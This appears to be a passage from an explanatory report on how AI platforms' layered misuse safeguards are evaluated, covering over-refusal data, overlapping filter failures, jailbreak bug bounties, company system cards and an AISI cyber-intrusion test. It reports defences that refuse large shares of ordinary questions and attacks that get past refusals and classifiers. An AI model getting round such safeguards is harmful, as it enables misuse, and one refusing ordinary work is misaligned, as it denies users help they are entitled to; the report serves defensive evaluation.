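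False refusals should also be compared with those of the unprotected model. On 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the combination raised refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check produced 16 of the 49 refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so the researchers attribute most of the increase to the input layer. That holds for Llama, but unprotected Qwen already refused 24 of these prompts. The defence therefore added 25 refusals on Qwen, and the output check's 16 account for most of them.

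In an earlier version of the defence, one layer could switch off another. That version applied the input defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, in order to spare harmless users. The classifier classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers removed the classifier.

### Costs in usefulness and computing

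Refusals are only one of the drawbacks of defences. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on six open models and also measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, running time and energy use. They tested the defences one at a time, so their results don't show how layers interact.

The most protective defence, Self-Defend, cut the share of unsafe questions that Mistral-7B accepted from 28% to 1%, but raised outright refusals of ordinary user questions from 2.0% to 67.7%. SmoothLLM, which queries the model several times, made Llama-3.1-8B take six times as long to reply and use six times as much energy, but reduced unsafe acceptances only from 7.5% to 7.0%. Adding the guard model LlamaGuard to Llama lowered accuracy on health questions from 53% to 15% but didn't change accuracy on school mathematics, so a company that tested only mathematics would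 have missed the drop.

A simple filter for improbable text led to outright refusals of more than 40% of ordinary questions on all six models and barely reduced unsafe answers on most of them. These results make it hard to accept the paper's recommendation of the filter as the safest default for general assistants, which the paper bases on the filter's small effect on accuracy and speed. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into answers and refusals, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand.

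### Where the studies agree

All four studies give reasons to doubt that a layer's score when tested alone shows how much it adds to the other layers. Their results on adding a second layer seem to conflict. Karne found almost no gain from a second monitor, while Bayoumi and colleagues found a substantial gain from an output check, at least on Qwen. The most likely explanation is that Karne's monitors all judged the request, whereas the output check had new information to judge, the model's response.

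*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) also supports this, with tests of checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, a set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the rate expected under independence. Adding more rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed.

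However, the fixed rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover, even though nobody in the study was trying to evade them. Yang also does not claim that the rules and judges are independent, because there were too few data to establish this.

### From small open models to commercial platforms

None of these studies tested attacks on a commercial platform. The models in the August, November and July studies have roughly 4 to 16 billion parameters, and Karne's have 31 and 32 billion. None of the stacks included account checks, monitoring across conversations or suspension, and the studies worked mostly or entirely in English. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. A more capable model may be better at checking its own replies, as the difference between Qwen and Llama suggests, but its developer may also have tuned its filters to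 allow more borderline questions.

Some findings are more likely to carry over. Karne's main pattern appeared in models from two developers. Yang's judges were commercial models from the Claude and GPT families, and their mistakes still overlapped. The two controls are useful on any platform: testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, and repeating the attack to see how much results vary by chance. An outsider can repeat the attack but can't test the unprotected model, because a company's app offers no way to turn a filter off. Outsiders also may not know which model they are testing. Yang requested one version of Claude and received another in 50 of 112 batches. He discovered this because he had recorded the version returned with each reply.

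### When failures are too rare to compare

Correlation between two layers can only be measured if both sometimes fail. If one layer never misses, φ is undefined, and if it misses only two or three times, a single different outcome can change φ drastically. Attacks on unprotected Llama-2 succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the three control comparisons came out at 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The result after two runs agreed with Vicuna's, but it did not hold after the third.

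The full seven-layer stack on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks, which were three rounds on the same 100 requests and so not independent. Even with 300 independent attempts, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 1%. The stack also refused every harmless prompt in the test, so it would have been useless as a product.

Commercial filters may miss far less than these did, which would make joint misses harder to measure. If two layers each missed one harmful request in 1,000, with a φ of only 0.05, both would miss the same request about 51 times per million, some 50 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. A test with 10,000 harmful prompts would have a 60% chance of finding no joint misses, and finding ten would take about 200,000 prompts. The grader would also need to be as reliable as the layers. If it wrongly marked 1% of safe replies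 as harmful, it would report about 100 false failures in the smaller test, compared with about ten real misses by each layer.

Testers can produce more failures by removing the strongest layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, or by loosening the filters, but they are then measuring a different stack from the one in use. In Karne's tests, one internal monitor caught refused requests 13.5 times as often as answered ones at its strictest setting and 1.4 times as often at its loosest. Results from a loosened filter can therefore be badly wrong for the original. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider it an unsolved problem to measure overlap between safeguards that rarely fail.

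## How companies assess their own safeguards

Outsiders can't switch off a commercial platform's safeguard layers, so most public evidence about those layers comes from companies' self-assessments. The best-known kind is the system card, a report published with a new model that describes the model's abilities, the company's tests and the safeguards. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which state in advance which dangers they will test for and what protection each level of danger requires. *Safety Security Framework*, a sample framework from the nonprofit evaluator METR, has headings for model reports, adequacy assessments and the reporting of serious incidents.

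The test results in these documents come from company staff, hired red teams and bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Companies also make statements to public bodies, such as OpenAI's review of its own responses in the GAO test.

System cards are long, and companies revise them after publication. The one for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and the reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admits to skipping parts of it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. By the end of the month, it had corrected the card's health scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted, and added an appendix on two more models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further updates from October. Anyone quoting a figure from a card should therefore give the version's date.

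### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards ask a company to build its argument in a fixed order.

1. **State the requirements.** The company turns a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to". A test can show that the second statement is false. The company should also name the kinds of attacker it has in mind and its assumptions, since a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a well-funded group.
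2. **Describe the safeguards.** The company lists everything it plans to use. It can withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-team tests, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the company has gathered.
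4. **Plan to test again.** Safeguards that were good enough at launch can fail later, when people find new attacks.
5. **Justify the conclusion.** The company explains why the evidence and the plan for retesting are sufficient. The institute recommends showing this justification to outsiders for criticism and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

A template turns the principles in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* into a list of questions for developers to answer. The paper describes the template as lightweight.

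The institute accepts red-team tests of individual safeguards, although only tests of the full set measure their joint miss rate. It also sets no pass mark. The company sets the requirement in the first step and decides in the last step whether it has met it.

### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to decide how much protection is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs concerns an imaginary company whose model could help cause large-scale harm if used by a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

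Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the company records how many requests each tester has gotten it to answer after a given amount of time. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's.

The company tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The main test covers the trained refusals and the filters together, so the company doesn't have to guess how much their misses overlap.

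The next step compares the testers' effort with the persistence of real attackers. Let p(t) be the probability that an attempt lasting t days succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long attempts last, a the number of attempts per year and D the damage from each success. The expected damage per year is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company estimates this for a world without its model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds. Safeguards reduce p(t) by making the work take longer. A novice who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day needs r/Q days with an unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days with a protected one, where E(r) is the time needed to get past the safeguards.

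Suppose, for example, that an attack requires 100 answers from a model, which take 20 days to get at five a day, and that someone who gets them all has a 10% chance of success. If 40 people a year would keep going for 20 days, a model without safeguards would lead to an expected four successful attacks a year. If safeguards add 50 days, and only five people a year would keep going for all 70, the expected number falls to 0.5. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field, the extra 50 days disappear and the expected number returns to four.

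The imaginary company therefore keeps testing after launch. It sets a maximum acceptable risk and does not release a model that exceeds it. If later tests predict that the risk will pass the limit, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary.

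The method suits slow projects such as developing a biological weapon. Someone planning a shooting might need only a few answers, and a fix within a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving harms as an open question. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, since experts have to estimate how many people will try and how much damage a successful attempt would do. But critics can change one estimate and check whether the conclusion still holds, which they can't do with a general assurance that a platform is safe. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible paths.

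### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Few companies have published as much about a single safeguard as Anthropic has about its constitutional classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The main human tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of how Claude handles other kinds of violence.

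*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. About 183 active participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a single method that would get ten forbidden questions answered. The company offered up to $15,000 per report. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, this prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

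Anthropic then built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Automated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The bug bounty participants had not attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of testing and the small increase in refusals come from two different systems.

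In one bounty report, the output filter flagged the harmful reply, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user, so the attack at first looked like a complete success. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the error.

The 2025 study also tested combinations of layers. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding the output filter lowered it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers. But the participants had written their prompts to beat the full system, not the weaker combinations.

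In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

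*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs from the next round of work. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
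| One filter that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two such filters, the cheaper one screening for the other | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, screened by a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in added computation is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.

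The evidence that the final version is also the most secure is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. At the rate for the previous two-filter design, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The evidence for reading the prompt and reply together is better. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three designs that do this, less than half the rate for the older design, although Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty payments between tests.

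Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. The bounty participants had not found one for the two-filter design either, but a footnote reports that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which may be older than the footnote, states that no attack on the two-filter design got all eight questions answered in full detail. The results support the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but they can't rule them out.

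Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the final version refuses more often than either of the two designs before it. Still, 0.05% is low. Even if all of those refusals were mistakes, the classifiers would wrongly block about 500 queries in a million. Scientists may be refused more often than average, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

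The probe's scores on known attacks were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe shares fewer weaknesses with an external classifier. Combining the probe with the better external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the results. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination.

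### What recent system cards report

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mostly reports results for each layer of safeguards separately. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI switched off the production safeguards and measured how often the model itself refused. On a fixed set of attacks, Astra resisted 91.5% of those involving cybersecurity and 98.3% of those meant to get help with severe violence, compared with 59.0% and 48.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because attack programs had written these prompts to beat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from a program it had not used in training.

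OpenAI tested its misuse monitors and the model's refusals on different sets of examples, so readers can't calculate how often both would miss the same request. The company says it trained the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This aim is sensible, but the system card's chapter on safeguards gives no measurement of how much their failures still overlap.

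The closest thing to a whole-platform result comes from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The protected model refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's test of the model without its monitors, 99.8% of responses to the most severe biology prompts were safe. Extra safeguards are unlikely to have made the model less safe, so the gap probably reflects different requests and definitions of failure. SecureBio had noted in an earlier test that answers counted as failures can vary greatly in risk.

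The card reports that Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts in OpenAI's test, up from 1.1% for its predecessor, and 4.7% in SecureBio's, up from 1%. Yet the card's opening summary describes Astra as better at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. That claim is based on a broader set of topics and may well be correct, but a biologist who read only the summary would get the wrong impression about refusals in biology.

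In its section on account enforcement, OpenAI lists possible responses, from extra monitoring to a ban, and explains that thresholds vary by product. It does not say how long it usually takes to suspend an account or how many harmful answers a user might get first. Clymer and colleagues' method would require such figures to estimate how much bans slow an attacker down.

Anthropic's recent cards allow a different comparison, because the company releases the same model with two levels of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) covers both versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the outside review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable adds classifiers, so comparing the two works much like an ablation. In the card for the previous versions, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its classifiers passed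 those tasks to Opus 4.8. This result measures the model and classifiers together, but benchmark tasks aren't disguised to get past a filter. The card also covers internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic also tests for false refusals. Another of its cards has a separate section on harmless requests, alongside those on harmful requests and longer conversations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's report that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model. Like the 85% cut in biology diversions, this figure is not a false refusal rate, since one session can contain many requests.

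Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a method similar to the institute's. It aims to justify releases with safety cases, which would be arguments either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards prevent its misuse. Because this is a method for assessing models, the paper has no miss rates or suspension times to compare with the other companies' results.

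### The incentives of self-assessment

A company knows things about its platform that outsiders have to guess. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read the model's hidden reasoning and the internal rules behind the safeguards. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. The four outside firms OpenAI hired could see which safeguard had blocked them, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI describes the two results in different terms, so they are only loosely comparable, but it says that inside access makes weaknesses easier to find.

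Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Some material is too dangerous to circulate widely. For example, OpenAI tests its biology safeguards against detailed attack scenarios, which it shares only with selected outsiders.

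Self-assessments sometimes contain unwelcome results. OpenAI's card reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic published the successful attacks on its public demonstration and paid the four winners $55,000.

The main objection is that the company being judged chooses the tests, the threshold for failure and the words that describe the result. For the four hired firms, OpenAI defined a serious jailbreak as one that unlocked forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough to be useful. That is reasonable, but "no serious jailbreaks" means only that no jailbreak met that definition. Under the definition in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an attack that got full answers to five of the eight questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability.

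Companies also rate danger on different scales. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" the same week Anthropic placed Mythos in a lower category of its own framework, although the two models scored similarly on shared benchmarks. Readers can't tell from the labels which model is more dangerous.

Some claims depend on tests that only the company can run. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, a security failure that led the company to tighten controls on its own training and testing. The claim rests on tests OpenAI ran after the incident, and the company has an interest in a favorable result.

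A company has an interest in finding its safeguards adequate, because otherwise it may have to delay a product, restrict it or spend more on protection. Clymer and colleagues try to limit this conflict of interest among testers by recommending that they earn large sums for beating the safeguards and own no shares in the company. The executives who decide whether to release the model face no such rule. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership made that decision with the help of an internal Safeguards Report. The public card contains only a summary of the report, because the full version includes details that could help attackers.

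## The evidence an outside evaluator needs

A system card gives a company's results but rarely the records behind them, so readers can't tell whether another tester would have got the same figures. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists outside assessment of safeguards, both individually and within the whole system, as an open problem. Most safety tests cover individual models, and companies may have little incentive to give outsiders the access that broader studies need. Even with access, an evaluator has to know what to ask for, which depends on the claim being evaluated.

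### Five common claims

| Company's claim | Evidence it requires | What the usual figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses" | Replies from the exact version in use, with filters off, to harmful and harmless requests that the company did not choose | How the model handles other prompts, and how many harmless ones it refuses |
| "The filters catch what the model misses" | The filters' verdict on each request that the model answered, and runs with single layers off | How many of the filters' catches the model would have refused anyway |
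| "We detect and suspend abusers" | Test accounts that break the rules in known ways, with the time and number of harmful replies before suspension | How many abusers the company never noticed |
| "Parents are notified" | Linked test accounts, records of alerts sent and read, and the share of teenagers with a linked parent | How many dangerous chats led to no alert |
| "The flaw has been fixed" | The original attempt repeated on the old and new versions, new variants of it, and false refusals before and after | Whether the same weakness remains open to a different prompt |

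The first claim is the easiest to test, but a refusal rate means little unless the evaluator knows the test settings. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the security firm SPLX ran more than 1,000 adversarial prompts against GPT-5 in three configurations. GPT-5 failed 89% of the tests with no safety layers, 43% with basic safety instructions and 45% with SPLX's own hardened instructions. Quoting only the 89% would be misleading, because ChatGPT's users never use the model without safety layers.

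OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account may therefore be testing stricter safeguards than a new user would face.

Separate scores for the model and the filters don't give their joint miss rate, so the table includes verdicts from both on the same requests and runs with one layer turned off at a time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks companies for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the trained refusals. AISI also notes that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Evaluators who test the parts separately should publish the assumptions they use to combine the results.

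The number of accounts a company suspends is not enough to work out what share of abusers it catches, since a thousand bans a month could mean 90% or 1%. An evaluator can estimate that share for specific kinds of abuse by trying them from test accounts. A random sample of accounts that nobody flagged could reveal other kinds, although it would have to be very large if abuse is rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests random sampling of logs for a related purpose, finding AI systems that a company has not shown its auditors.

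Suspensions can also interfere with research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which would have interrupted the tests and could have biased the results. This is some evidence that companies act against accounts that openly send many harmful queries, but much weaker evidence about how they treat a person who sends a few carefully worded ones.

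Parental alerts depend on several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose 30% of teenagers in danger have a linked parent account, the platform raises an alert in half of those cases, and parents read 80% of the alerts in time. A parent would then be informed in time in only 12% of cases. Testing only the alert would miss the largest loss, the 70% of teenagers without a linked account. An announcement is even weaker evidence than such a test. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that when OpenAI previewed new teen protections in September 2025, it promised "a focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible that year.

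To check a fix, an evaluator has to know how often the original attack worked. If it worked one time in five, five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. It takes 14 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and also attacks it with new automated methods. Reruns can show that known attacks have stopped working, but new attempts are needed to find out whether the underlying weakness is gone.

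*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that auditors verify that a fix addresses the root cause rather than specific prompts. It also recommends a cryptographic check that the model in use is the one that passed the safety tests. Even an evaluator with privileged access may not be able to confirm a fix. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards during AISI's testing, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

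### A record of every attempt

For each attempt, the evaluator should have the date, the exact versions of the model and filters, and the settings. These include the system prompt, the filters' thresholds, any tools such as web search, and the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary. The transcript should be complete, including refused attempts and any text a filter withheld. The log should show which layer acted and when, because a filter may act after part of the reply has already reached the user.

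Summaries are hard to correct later. When Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined published attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that auditors need enough computing power to rerun tests, tools for searching logs, and quick answers from company staff.

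The evaluator also needs the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A platform that answered all ten would look much less safe than it was. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 and traced one test score to requests to translate disallowed content, a use its policies permit.

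A company can also overrate its safeguards by testing them on prompts they already handle well. The evaluator should therefore supply some of the prompts and keep them from the company until the test is over. AISI also writes down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions before it gets access to a model. This makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results.

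Evaluators can also use prompts from real traffic, which were not written for a test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. This method should show what ordinary users encounter better than a set of attacks would. But determined attackers are probably rare in such a sample, and the earlier replies in each conversation come from the earlier model.

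### Who decides what counts as harmful

In large tests, the grader is usually another language model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with the majority votes of human graders on 596 replies. Of every 100 replies that people considered harmful, three general chat models recognised between 6 and 65. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were harmless. A platform could therefore look roughly ten times safer with one grader than with another.

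Graders can also label far too many harmless replies as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an automated grader had flagged all 6,642 replies in the sample as harmful, but human raters agreed on only 1,437. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but its scores cluster at the harmless end, which is consistent with the lower count. The raters used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance, at level three, as harmful. Starting at level four instead would have lowered their count.

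A grader's overall accuracy is not enough to make comparisons fair. If α is the true share of harmful replies, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured share is:

measured share = (share of harmful replies recognised) × α + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In one example, half the replies from each of two systems are harmful, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it correctly flags 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system appears safer, although the two are equally safe. Evaluators therefore need the grading rules and a sample of human judgements for each platform.

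### Replies, conversations, users and completed tasks

A failure rate also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose two platforms each serve 100 users, and each user has two conversations of ten replies. Both platforms give 20 harmful replies in total, but platform A gives all of them to one user, while platform B gives them to 20 different users. A workable attack plan takes ten harmful replies to the same person, so only the one user on platform A receives enough for a plan.

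| Unit | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are harmful | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 1% | 10% |
| Users who get a harmful reply | 1% | 20% |
| Users who complete the plan | 1% | 0% |

Given the same transcripts, only A would pass a standard that allows no more than 2% of users to get a harmful reply, and only B would pass one that allows nobody to complete the plan.

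Companies use several of these units. In the standard tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI grades only the final reply, so a conversation that ends in a refusal can pass even if an earlier reply was harmful. In its tests with changing conversations, OpenAI checks every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. This catches the earlier failure but can make it look small, since one harmful reply out of 20 still gives a score of 95%. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65% to 80% cut in replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. That figure doesn't show how many people still got at least one such reply.

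An evaluator who counts replies can also miss a harmful task. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of danger may be spread across messages. A grader who read those messages one at a time might pass them all.

Attack success rates are similarly ambiguous because some count attempts and others count goals. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 replies per goal and needed only one to succeed, while the second had one reply per goal. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. The researchers then sent 160 unaltered prompts to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, compared with 31% in an earlier study that used one reply per prompt. The two studies used different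 graders, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra tries.

The best unit to count depends on the harm. One reply may be enough to endanger a person in crisis, so the share of users who get such a reply matters most. For a long technical project, counting completed tasks is more informative. If testers publish complete transcripts, others can count either way.

### What a number of tests can show

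One harmful reply refutes the claim that a platform never gives one, but it doesn't show how often harmful replies occur. A tester who gets one failure in ten independent attempts can conclude only that the true failure rate is between about 0.3% and 45%, with 95% confidence. If the tester publishes the failure without the number of attempts, readers can't estimate the rate.

A test with no failures gives an upper limit. If each attempt has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent attempts with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

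(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, and a claim of "below 0.1%" requires about 3,000. The same rule applies to false refusals when the trials use harmless requests instead of harmful ones.

The bound holds only for the kind of trial that the tester ran. If the tester sent 300 direct questions in English from new accounts, the results support "below 1%" for questions like these on that version of the platform, but not for other languages, long conversations or people who adapt their prompts. Repeats can also make a test look larger than it is. If the 300 trials consist of 30 requests sent ten times each, and the platform always treats the same request the same way, the tester has effectively run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

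Selective publication weakens the result further. A platform with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-trial test without a failure. A company that ran 20 such tests would have about a 63% chance of at least one test with no failures. If it published only that test, readers would wrongly conclude that the rate was probably below 1%. The evaluator therefore needs a list of every test the company ran, including those it left out of the system card.

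### Harm beyond what is already available

An answer can break a platform's rules without making anyone more dangerous, because it may be wrong or easy to find elsewhere. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a model had complied, and they counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would not work. Such labels measure whether a safeguard failed. To estimate the potential harm, an evaluator has to ask what the answer adds to the information and tools the user already has, which researchers call uplift.

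Subject experts can judge whether a reply is correct, how hard the information would be to find elsewhere and what else a person would need. AISI has experts write scoring guides that list the essential parts of a good answer, and it uses experts' scores to calibrate its automated graders. Expert review is much cheaper than a study with many participants, but an expert may misjudge what a beginner would find difficult.

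A controlled study measures how much an AI platform helps people complete a task and how much its safeguards reduce that help. Researchers give the same task to three groups. The first has only existing tools, such as a search engine, the second also has the protected platform, and the third has existing tools and the model without safeguards. Suppose 10% of the first group complete the task, 12% of the second, and 30% of the third. The platform then adds two percentage points, and the safeguards prevent another 18. Evaluators need the first group to see that most of the 12% did not need the AI, and the third to tell effective safeguards from a weak model.

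Small studies often can't detect such differences. If 10 of 100 people succeed with search alone and 15 of 100 succeed with both search and the AI, the estimated gain is five points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14. AISI adds that these studies take a long time and can't cover every danger. The tasks also have to be harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones, so the results are useful only to the extent that the two are similar.

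A chatbot can make public information more dangerous by collecting scattered facts, adapting them to one person's situation and helping when something goes wrong. In some cases, the added harm may not come from information at all. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits argue that ChatGPT reinforced the user's violent thinking, and a study of how many people complete a technical task would not measure that.

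### The December 2026 cyber test

AISI's test of two OpenAI models shows how stated conditions limit a conclusion. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI examined whether the models could break into a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zorz (2026) lists most of the conditions below in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

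| Condition | What it means for the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The test did not measure whether the platform would have refused, blocked or suspended anyone |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack | Active defenders might have stopped some runs |
| A router setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from outside | The models could skip the step of first breaking into exposed machines |
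| Some Windows protections were off, and security updates dated from before September 2026 | A fully updated network might have been harder to enter |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks are very different |
| The models worked without human help | A skilled person working with the model might do better |

If the 12 runs were independent, they support a success rate of at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra under these conditions, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. That rating concerns what the models can do, so a test without safeguards is appropriate evidence, although the setup error and the absence of defenders made the task easier.

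AISI's test did not measure how often an attacker would get past the safeguards on ChatGPT or any other deployed product. On a public platform, an attacker would also have to evade refusals, filters and monitoring, perhaps for many hours. But the result makes a failure of those safeguards more serious. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. A user who got past the safeguards on either Astra model could now get help with a much harder target.

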